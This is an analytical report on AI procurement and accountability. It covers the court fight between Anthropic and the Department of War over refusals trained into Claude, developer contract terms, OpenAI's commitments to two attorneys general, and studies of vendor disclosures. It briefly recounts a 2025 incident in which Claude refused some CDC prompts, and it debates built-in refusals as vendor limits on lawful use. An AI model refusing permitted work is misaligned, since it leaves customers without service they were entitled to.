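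Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it.

The memo also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. Michael later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a military commander would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier.

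Finally, the memo complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, says media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

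### Two courts and two laws

The Department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, both on 9 March. The California case concerned section 3252 of the military procurement code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. But she accepted that the Department can choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

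The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation in this sense, even with "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

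Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling, because the two statutes define the risk differently. But the courts reached opposite results on free speech and due process, although Lin was also ruling on the much broader orders of 27 February.

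The FASCSA designation therefore remains in force. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Department, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using them. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, but he based this on only three major cases since 2018.

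The majority's reading of "manipulate" matters to other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a developer that has accepted the Department's terms probably faces less risk.

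### What rivals accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of the break.

Lin's order does not give the terms that OpenAI, Google or xAI accepted. It mentions OpenAI's terms only through a news article about a memo Amodei sent to his staff that day. In the memo, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Department "safety theater", and described much of the two parties' messaging as lies. Amodei runs a competitor and had just lost the customer, so his memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract contains.

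Hegseth's January memorandum is better evidence of the terms the Department wanted from everyone. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law and the Department's own policies are the main limits on the customer. The table compares these limits with the two kinds that Anthropic placed on Claude.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A usage policy written into the contract | The developer and the customer, by agreement | The customer; Anthropic has no direct view of how the Department uses Claude |
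| Refusals trained into the model | The developer, by training a new model | The user sees each refusal; Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, so it would not know if someone got round one |
| Existing law | Congress, and the courts when they interpret it | Courts and congressional committees, if the use comes to light |
| The Department's own policy | The Department | Mainly the Department |

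When a developer announces that the military will not use its model for mass surveillance, it could be describing any of these rows. A reader can tell which by checking whether the contract would still forbid the use if Congress or the Department changed its rules. If it would not, the contract only requires the customer to follow the law in force at the time, which the customer had to do anyway.

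Even a contract that repeats the law can be useful, because it may give the developer a right to end the deal after a breach. But the developer would first have to learn of the breach.

### The Department's case

In a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces may act. Voters can remove a president and Congress can prohibit a kind of surveillance, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own limits, the Department would have to follow different rules for each model, and a company could change its view after the military had come to rely on its product.

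The Department also had a practical worry about reliability. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so it is hard to predict when one will refuse. The government pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A refusal during a military operation would be much more serious. Even a Lawfare article that argued the designation had serious legal problems accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability.

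These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they are a much weaker case for cutting Anthropic off from other customers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch. The Department replied in court that ordinary procurement rules would not address cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and another company chose the model. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules appeared to cover it.

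The appeals court gave the Department more latitude, declining in April to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war.

### The developer's case

Anthropic's first argument was also about reliability, as Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He said the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. Lin noted in the order that language models can make skewed or mistaken judgements, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

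The developer knows things about a model's training that a customer does not. But the Department has evidence of its own, since it and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for use. An argument based on reliability also weakens as models improve. If tests showed that Claude made fewer errors than human operators, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

Anthropic's concern about surveillance was partly about reliability. It worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about the law, and building the model gives the company no special authority to make it.

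Still, a company does not need special authority to decline a sale, and most suppliers can do so without explaining themselves. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the Department, and asked only not to supply Claude for two uses. The difficulty is that it wanted to keep selling Claude for everything else, so the Department would have had to build its operations around the two exceptions.

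### What refusing cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100m a year. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of government actions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Department.

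The gap arises because an ordinary customer can withdraw only its own business, which limits what it can threaten under the compliance rule. Hegseth tried to withdraw other companies' business as well. The government later conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, but before any court ruled, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

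Anthropic has since said that the blacklisting has cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Both figures come from the company, which had a legal interest in showing harm. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then.

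It is unclear what happened to the original business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Rivals clearly gained some work, through OpenAI's agreement and the partner's switch, but the court's account gives no total.

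Neither side gave way on the central question. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions before the February deadline but kept the last two. The Department abandoned several of its arguments in court but still demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses.

Other parts of the government kept dealing with the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. A developer may therefore find it easier to refuse a term when it has something the customer cannot easily get elsewhere. A small vendor that depended on defence work could hardly have taken the same risk.

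The case may also make other developers more cautious about proposing limits. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Some employees of rival developers OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

### Why a limit on use is hard to check

Customers usually have trouble checking whether a developer meets safety conditions, but in this case the developer has trouble checking what the customer does. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy is a purely contractual limit that it has no technical means of enforcing.

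Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a press report or a conversation with a contractor. It could follow up by asking questions, but in his memo Michael treated Anthropic's question about a military operation as one reason for the designation. That may discourage developers from asking about possible breaches.

Complete records of the prompts and the model's answers would not settle every case, so an inspector would also need to see how the whole system works. A request to summarise ten phone records looks the same whether it belongs to a single criminal investigation or to a programme that covers millions of people. With weapons, the important fact is often whether a person approves the strike, and that approval may happen in a different system after Claude has answered.

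A drafter could give this job to a government employee with a security clearance, such as the Department's inspector general. The inspector would read the prompts with the highest risk scores, examine the systems that use Claude's answers, and tell Anthropic only whether there had been a breach. The Department would not have to share any secrets with Anthropic. Anthropic would have to trust an official inside the organisation it was checking, but it would know more than it does now.

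The contract would also need a remedy for breach. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Department has already deployed, so its main options would be to end the agreement or withhold the next version. A written limit probably has some effect even without inspection or a strong remedy, because officials and their lawyers do not usually plan to break a contract.

Refusals trained into the model do not depend on anyone reporting a breach, so they are the closest thing to a limit that enforces itself. The appeals court called such refusals manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, after the government dropped its claim about deployed models, the court found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. Yet the Department tests each new version before using it, so it can check for unwanted refusals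 and decline a version that has too many.

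## Contracts between companies: what developers promise and what they decline

Most customers accept a frontier developer's standard business terms instead of negotiating as the Defense Department did. Those terms are public, so they are direct evidence of what developers promise customers with little bargaining power. Larger customers can ask for amendments, but signed contracts between companies usually stay private.

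### What the standard terms promise

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business use of their models. OpenAI issued a new edition in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that the new edition has the same limit on liability, and the site's *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes identical exceptions. OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers, which GSA approved in April 2026, shows what changes a government customer can get.

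In the table, a liability cap is the most one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages.

| Term | OpenAI, standard (2025) | OpenAI, US federal (2026) | Anthropic, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities | The same, and no cap for fraud or for injury or death from negligence | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no cap for indemnities |
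| Performance warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | The same | None; outputs come "as is" |
| Copyright indemnity | Yes, uncapped, with exclusions | Yes, uncapped, with exclusions | Yes, uncapped, with exclusions |
| Security | A separate list of measures, which OpenAI may change | The same | Reasonable care for confidential information; a separate addendum covers data |
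| Audit | A copy of the latest security audit report, once a year | The same | No audit right in the main terms |
| Notice of changes to the service | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | The government must consent to a material reduction | None in the main terms |
| What the customer must indemnify | Misuse, its own applications and its content | Nothing | Misuse and its own inputs |

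Less is clear about Google and Microsoft. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud also ties its cap to twelve months' fees. In 2020 Google Cloud promised customers at least 12 months' notice before significantly changing an interface in a way that would break their software. Such notice helps customers keep their programs running, but a model can start giving different answers through an unchanged interface. Microsoft was among the first large companies to offer an indemnity for copyright claims.

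OpenAI's warranty might let customers hold the company to its safety claims. The federal version defines "documentation" to include any documentation OpenAI makes public. A customer could argue that this includes model cards, and that a false statement in one about the model's safeguards would therefore breach the warranty. OpenAI would probably reply that documentation means technical instructions. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules.

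OpenAI has made its security promises more flexible. Its earlier business terms listed duties in the contract itself, such as multi-factor authentication for employees. The 2025 agreement instead refers to a separate OpenAI document, whose November 2024 edition includes encryption of stored data and controls on staff computers. If OpenAI materially weakens these measures, the customer may terminate, but only within five business days of the update. The clause does not require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer could lose this right before noticing the change. Federal buyers have five days from when they become aware of the update.

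The clause on notice of changes has a similar gap. OpenAI must tell a standard customer about an update that materially reduces what the service can do. If an update makes the model more capable but weakens its safeguards, the clause does not clearly apply. GSA's new clause, by contrast, requires seven days' notice of a material change that weakens guardrails.

### A $5m loss under a $200,000 cap

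Suppose a company pays a developer $200,000 a year and loses $5m because the model fails. It can recover at most $200,000, or 4% of its loss. If it became a customer three months ago and has paid $50,000, it can recover at most $50,000.

Both developers also exclude most claims for lost profits. If the $5m consists of $4.5m in lost profits and $500,000 in direct costs, the exclusion reduces the claim to $500,000 and the cap then reduces it to $200,000. The customer must still prove that the developer broke a promise or was negligent. Since neither developer promises accurate outputs, a wrong answer alone may not entitle the customer to compensation.

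A customer whose data leaks because OpenAI breached its own security measures can claim lost profits, which OpenAI's contract normally excludes. Damages are still capped at a year's fees unless the customer shows gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Developers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A developer charges the same price whether its model drafts birthday messages or checks bridge designs, and the customer knows far more about what is at stake. Without a cap, the developer would have to raise its prices for everyone or turn away customers in risky fields. The customer can also have a person check the output, and Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for doing so where appropriate.

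A liability cap weakens the developer's incentive to prevent failures that only it can prevent. In an invented example, 20 customers like the one above face a 10% chance that the same fault costs each of them $5m, so the expected harm is $10m. The developer would owe at most $4m if the fault occurred, so its expected liability is $400,000. If all 20 customers then left, it would also lose $4m in annual fees, which brings its expected loss to $800,000. A $1m precaution that removed the fault would prevent the full $10m of expected harm, but the developer would expect to lose money by taking it.

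A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a separate, higher liability cap for specific safety promises, for example $5m if the developer skips an agreed test. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct might also help, because a developer that knowingly skipped a promised test would find it hard to argue that the breach was accidental. But OpenAI's standard agreement contains no promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a customer would have to negotiate one first.

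### Why developers cover copyright but seldom other harm

Several companies introduced indemnities for copyright claims at around the same time. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reported near the end of 2023 that Anthropic had followed Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock in offering one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its standard customers a comparable indemnity for injuries or financial losses.

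Much of the difference comes from how well developers can predict the claims. The developer knows what data it used to train the model, and the customer cannot find out. If a court case depends on whether that training was lawful, the developer has to defend the training on its own account anyway. The exclusions also remove most of the claims the developer cannot foresee. Anthropic, for example, does not cover claims that arise because a customer altered an output, combined it with other technology, supplied infringing material itself or used the output as a trademark. A promise to cover injuries would be much harder to limit in this way, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it. A wrong number may do little harm in a quiz but serious harm in a drug dose.

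Fear of large losses is a less convincing explanation, because developers left the copyright indemnity uncapped even though a ruling against their training data could affect all their customers at once. They may have judged such a ruling unlikely, or expected it to do them so much direct damage that their customers' claims would add little.

Customer pressure probably explains the timing, because once several rivals offered the indemnity, a developer without one was at a disadvantage. OpenAI's federal agreement suggests that customers can also get developers to accept more liability for physical harm. Unlike the standard agreement, it removes the liability cap when negligence causes injury or death. The sentence removing the cap calls OpenAI "Licensor", which the rest of the agreement does not, so the wording probably came from a standard government form. An agency would still have to prove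 negligence, and ordinary financial losses remain capped. Even so, OpenAI accepted more liability for physical harm when the buyer's rules left less room for negotiation.

Smaller vendors may offer less than the frontier developers. According to State of AI, an online compilation, the contract-data firm TermScout found in March 2025 that 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, 88% capped their own liability, and 17% of contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation. The compilation misstates Anthropic's current liability cap, so these figures are only a rough guide.

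### Safety conditions that developers impose on customers

An indemnity can include a safety condition. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses its protection against copyright claims over outputs if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. If a publisher switches off a filter to make its product faster and an output then leads to a $3m copyright claim, the publisher may have to pay the whole sum itself.

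The condition is well designed in some respects. Leaving a filter on is usually little trouble for the customer, and the protection at stake has no cap. OpenAI doesn't need to inspect customers in advance, because they have to come to it to claim the money. But as with an insurance condition checked only after a claim, customers who think a claim is unlikely have little reason to comply. The condition also covers only "relevant" features, so a customer who switched off a filter for violent content might still be protected against a claim about a copied poem.

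Developers also reserve the right to check on their customers. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes they are breaking its usage policy, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes. If a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's misuse, the customer must cover the cost, without any cap.

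The US government accepted more detailed duties in an addendum to OpenAI's federal agreement. The addendum covers services that OpenAI runs under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud products. An agency that builds a chat tool on OpenAI's models must restrict it to certain topics or ground its answers in trusted documents. The agency must use software that detects abusive content and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe abuse. A person must review any code the model writes before the agency uses it.

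As models begin to act for their users, developers are also assigning responsibility for those actions. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its use restrictions and indemnification clause to cover AI agents. These terms give customers a reason to supervise agents closely, but customers cannot retrain an agent that keeps ignoring instructions.

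### When the injured person never signed

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If a shop's AI assistant gives advice that injures a shopper, she can sue the shop whatever its contract with its supplier says. The shop may then try to recover the money from the company that built the assistant, and that company may try to recover it from the model's developer. At each step, the amount recovered depends on the contract between the two companies.

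The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on AI liability in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the statement considers how existing English law would determine who is responsible when AI causes harm. An AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* summarised the draft as treating contract as the "primary – and often sole – basis" for dividing liability between companies in the supply chain.

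The taskforce took its map of that chain from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the map runs from data providers and foundation model developers, through application developers and hosting suppliers, to users and affected third parties. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports the institute's conclusion that the law in England and Wales gives businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against harms caused by AI assistants.

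Even when the law identifies who is responsible, a business that has accepted a liability cap may recover very little.

### Whether banks get more access

Most customers have to rely on reports. OpenAI's data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) lets a customer ask for an audit once a year at the customer's own expense, but only of how OpenAI processes data, and OpenAI may provide a summary report instead. The yearly security report covers policies, procedures and controls for OpenAI's services. A customer could not learn from the audit or the security report whether a model helps people make weapons.

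The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not include these rights. To use either company's model to approve payments, for instance, a bank would have to negotiate an amendment or buy through another supplier that agrees to grant them. Otherwise, it could use the model only for less important work.

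The law strengthens the bank's bargaining position because the bank cannot simply give way. A developer that refuses loses that part of the bank's business and can expect the same demand from every other bank in the EU. In OpenAI's federal agreement, by contrast, even a very large customer got only the ordinary yearly report where its rules did not require an inspection.

Few contracts between banks and developers are public, so it is uncertain how much access banks obtain in practice. The Act lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect the rights of other customers, so a developer may be able to offer a security certificate or a shared audit instead. Because the Act concerns continuity and security of service, a bank's inspectors could ask how OpenAI would restore a failed system, but they might have no right to see its tests for dangerous capabilities.

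### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted much more specific safety terms in October 2025, when it needed Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California controlled the company, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so both states could have challenged the plan.

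OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, says the nonprofit would then have focused on philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Their other terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

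The most important term concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

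These commitments mostly preserve arrangements OpenAI already had. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and the California agreement describes its right of approval as consistent with existing practice. That made the terms easier to accept than, for example, a new programme of outside tests. They still matter, because OpenAI had been planning to remove the nonprofit's control altogether. But the committee can stop a release without having any duty to do so, and neither document specifies what test result would require a delay.

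The attorneys general check compliance. Senior staff of the for-profit company must be available to meet with California's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Delaware would also monitor OpenAI quarterly. OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. California can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement does not provide for OpenAI to pay experts to test its models.

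Neither California nor OpenAI can end the agreement alone, and if OpenAI breaks it, California can sue in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said she will sue if necessary. But both states had the most leverage before the restructuring, when a refusal could have held up the whole plan. A lawsuit over a single unsafe release would be slower, and a judge might hesitate to overrule the committee on a technical question.

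Outsiders can check some of the commitments. By late October 2026, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, could not also sit on the for-profit board, which anyone can verify by comparing the two lists of directors. The for-profit company must also report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. But neither document requires anyone to publish what happens in the quarterly meetings or how often the committee has delayed a model. If the committee never announces an objection, the public cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong, settled its concerns in private or did not look for problems.

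The rule on directors also lets all the nonprofit's other directors sit on both boards. OpenAI must train them each year on their duty to the mission, but they would be supervising a company that they also help to run. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. He was describing its record before the agreement. If the committee stopped a release against the company's financial interest and someone made that public, it would be good evidence that he was wrong about the new arrangement.

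## Asking the developer: what questionnaires and disclosures bring back

A customer that cannot negotiate a contract or inspect a developer can still ask questions before it buys. Buyers do this often because it takes little effort. Federal agencies collect model cards under memorandum M-26-04, insurers send questionnaires to applicants, and many American cities and counties use a shared form called the AI FactSheet. Researchers have studied the FactSheet closely, but the vendors they interviewed were mostly small firms. The evidence on frontier developers comes from a separate study, in which researchers looked for public proof that companies had kept their promises to the White House.

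### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

The FactSheet comes from the GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023 and now includes more than 600 public-sector organisations. It has 23 open questions about what an AI system is for, what data trained it, how well it performs and who oversees it. In practice, vendors have to submit a completed sheet to be eligible to join the Coalition or sell to its members. But each vendor decides how much detail to give, and the Coalition mainly checks the answers for completeness rather than accuracy.

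In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a 3 meant specific detail. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies about how they completed or used the form.

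Vendors did best at explaining what their system was for and what its limits were, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another said it had trained its permit-review tool on old project files from municipal permitting departments. That was enough for a middle score, but such answers rarely named the municipalities, so a city could not tell whether the files resembled its own.

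Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number. (Elsewhere the paper gives 22 as the number of sheets with the lowest score on evaluation, and its appendix has sample answers but no count that would resolve the discrepancy.) The other sheets had some figures, but no performance answer earned the top score and no vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in "internal testing" but did not describe the test.

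The Coalition had asked for these numbers directly in one of its prompts, "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Some vendors responded instead with a business figure, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A buyer may well care about that, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

### Why the answers were vague

Several vendors worried that competitors would see their answers, because anything a company writes to a public agency may be released through a public records request. One interviewee warned that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Others saw the form as advertising, where few companies would want to feature their error rate. The Coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, where customers may first see the product, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it.

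Many vendors also build on a model that another company trained, and they cannot describe training data they have never seen. Contractors made the same complaint about GSA's clause.

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. Fear of competitors is a good reason to keep quiet about training methods, but a test score reveals very little to a rival. A vendor that builds on someone else's model can still test its own product. Performance figures are more likely missing because vendors gain nothing by giving detail. A good answer may require a test the vendor has never run, and a poor answer has no consequences if nobody checks more than whether the box is filled in. The sheets do not show whether a vendor had no results or chose not to share them.

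Buyers did not always ask for more information. In the study, one city finance specialist said they did not care how the AI was programmed, only how it solved the problem.

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form helps buyers and vendors start a conversation, but they advise the Coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could then ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it.

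This is plausible, but it rests on what participants said about their own relationships. The researchers did not follow purchases to see whether later conversations produced the missing numbers. Such conversations also take time and expertise, which smaller governments are often short of.

The findings may not apply to frontier developers. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at firms with 50 or fewer staff, and the ninth at a firm with no more than 200. A frontier developer has its own lawyers and testing teams, and it usually publishes a model card anyway. The interviewees also came from the network of a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other vendors may be less forthcoming.

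### What cities could ask for, and when

A city that gets a vague answer can press for a better one only if it has a suitable moment to ask. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves and depended entirely on vendors and other outsiders.

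In a formal competition, a city could put questions in its request for proposals, score the answers and add contract terms that required, for example, a plan for handling incidents or a way to audit the system's performance. Some cities borrowed questions from the FactSheet.

Vendors often refused to answer, usually citing intellectual property. Unsurprisingly, they would not hand over model weights or training datasets. But some also refused to say how accuracy differed between demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data, though a yes or no on the latter would hardly help a competitor.

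Most AI purchases never went through a formal competition. Employees could sign up for free tools, put a cheap subscription on a government purchasing card, accept a donated system or adopt a contract another government had negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software the city already used. In many of these cases, nobody sent the vendor any questions.

Cities exempt small purchases because they use price as a measure of risk, but price is a less reliable measure for AI than for office furniture. One city employee used a transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed confidential information about residents. The tool was free, so it would have fallen below any spending threshold.

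Vendors kept paid systems behind a paywall, so even in a formal purchase, cities had to negotiate and sign a contract before their staff could use the product. Shortlisted vendors might give live demonstrations, but city employees likened them to sales pitches. Cities often did not renegotiate contracts later, and three interviewees regretted terms they had agreed to before a system's harms became apparent. Most of what a city knows about a system while it can still decline to buy may therefore come from the vendor's written answers.

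Some cities did turn purchases down. In one, every AI purchase needed approval from an AI review, and the IT director rejected a purchase after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could advise but not block a sale, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. A vendor that knows this has little reason to answer the reviewers.

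Reviewers also need to understand the answers they receive. One privacy manager said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be acceptable.

Johnson and colleagues heard only from cities, and their sample leaned towards large ones. A small town probably has even less bargaining power, and some interviewees from smaller cities did not know what to ask.

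### What large developers publish

For large developers, the closest equivalent is a study of the White House commitments in which Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published, not on answers to a questionnaire.

The table gives the average score for each of the eight commitments. The last column uses the scores of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the end of 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

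| Commitment | All sixteen companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | 67% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
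| Protecting model weights | 23% | 44% |

The 92% for marking AI-generated content is inflated, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%. The 23% for protecting weights should probably be 17%, because it includes a perfect score for Palantir, which the paper's introduction lists among the companies that scored zero.

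Protecting weights ranks last in both columns, so the low average is not just due to including companies that develop few models of their own. Even among the Forum members, outsiders could confirm less than half of what the commitment covered.

Similar gaps appear within single commitments. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Joining a consortium takes a company very little effort, while giving a government access to a model takes staff time and may reveal something embarrassing.

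Public reporting followed the same pattern as the FactSheets. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five, all Forum members, reported safety evaluations. This suggests that frontier developers are more open about testing than smaller companies. But a company could earn the point for reporting safety evaluations with tests it chose itself. Some of the evidence also resembled a weak FactSheet answer. Amazon, for example, listed several kinds of red-teaming it had carried out on its Nova models but did not publish the results.

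A low score is stronger evidence of inaction for some commitments than for others. A company may keep its security measures secret because the details would help a thief, although at least one company had published evidence on each of the three weight-security indicators. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a poor excuse for that score, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

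Researchers can also test what companies do. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a LessWrong post, describes test reports sent to companies in February 2024 to see whether their reporting channels worked. Most companies did badly. A company that simply listed a contact email and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five. Google and Nvidia got perfect scores, though Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia zero for third-party reporting because they looked for rewards rather than a working channel.

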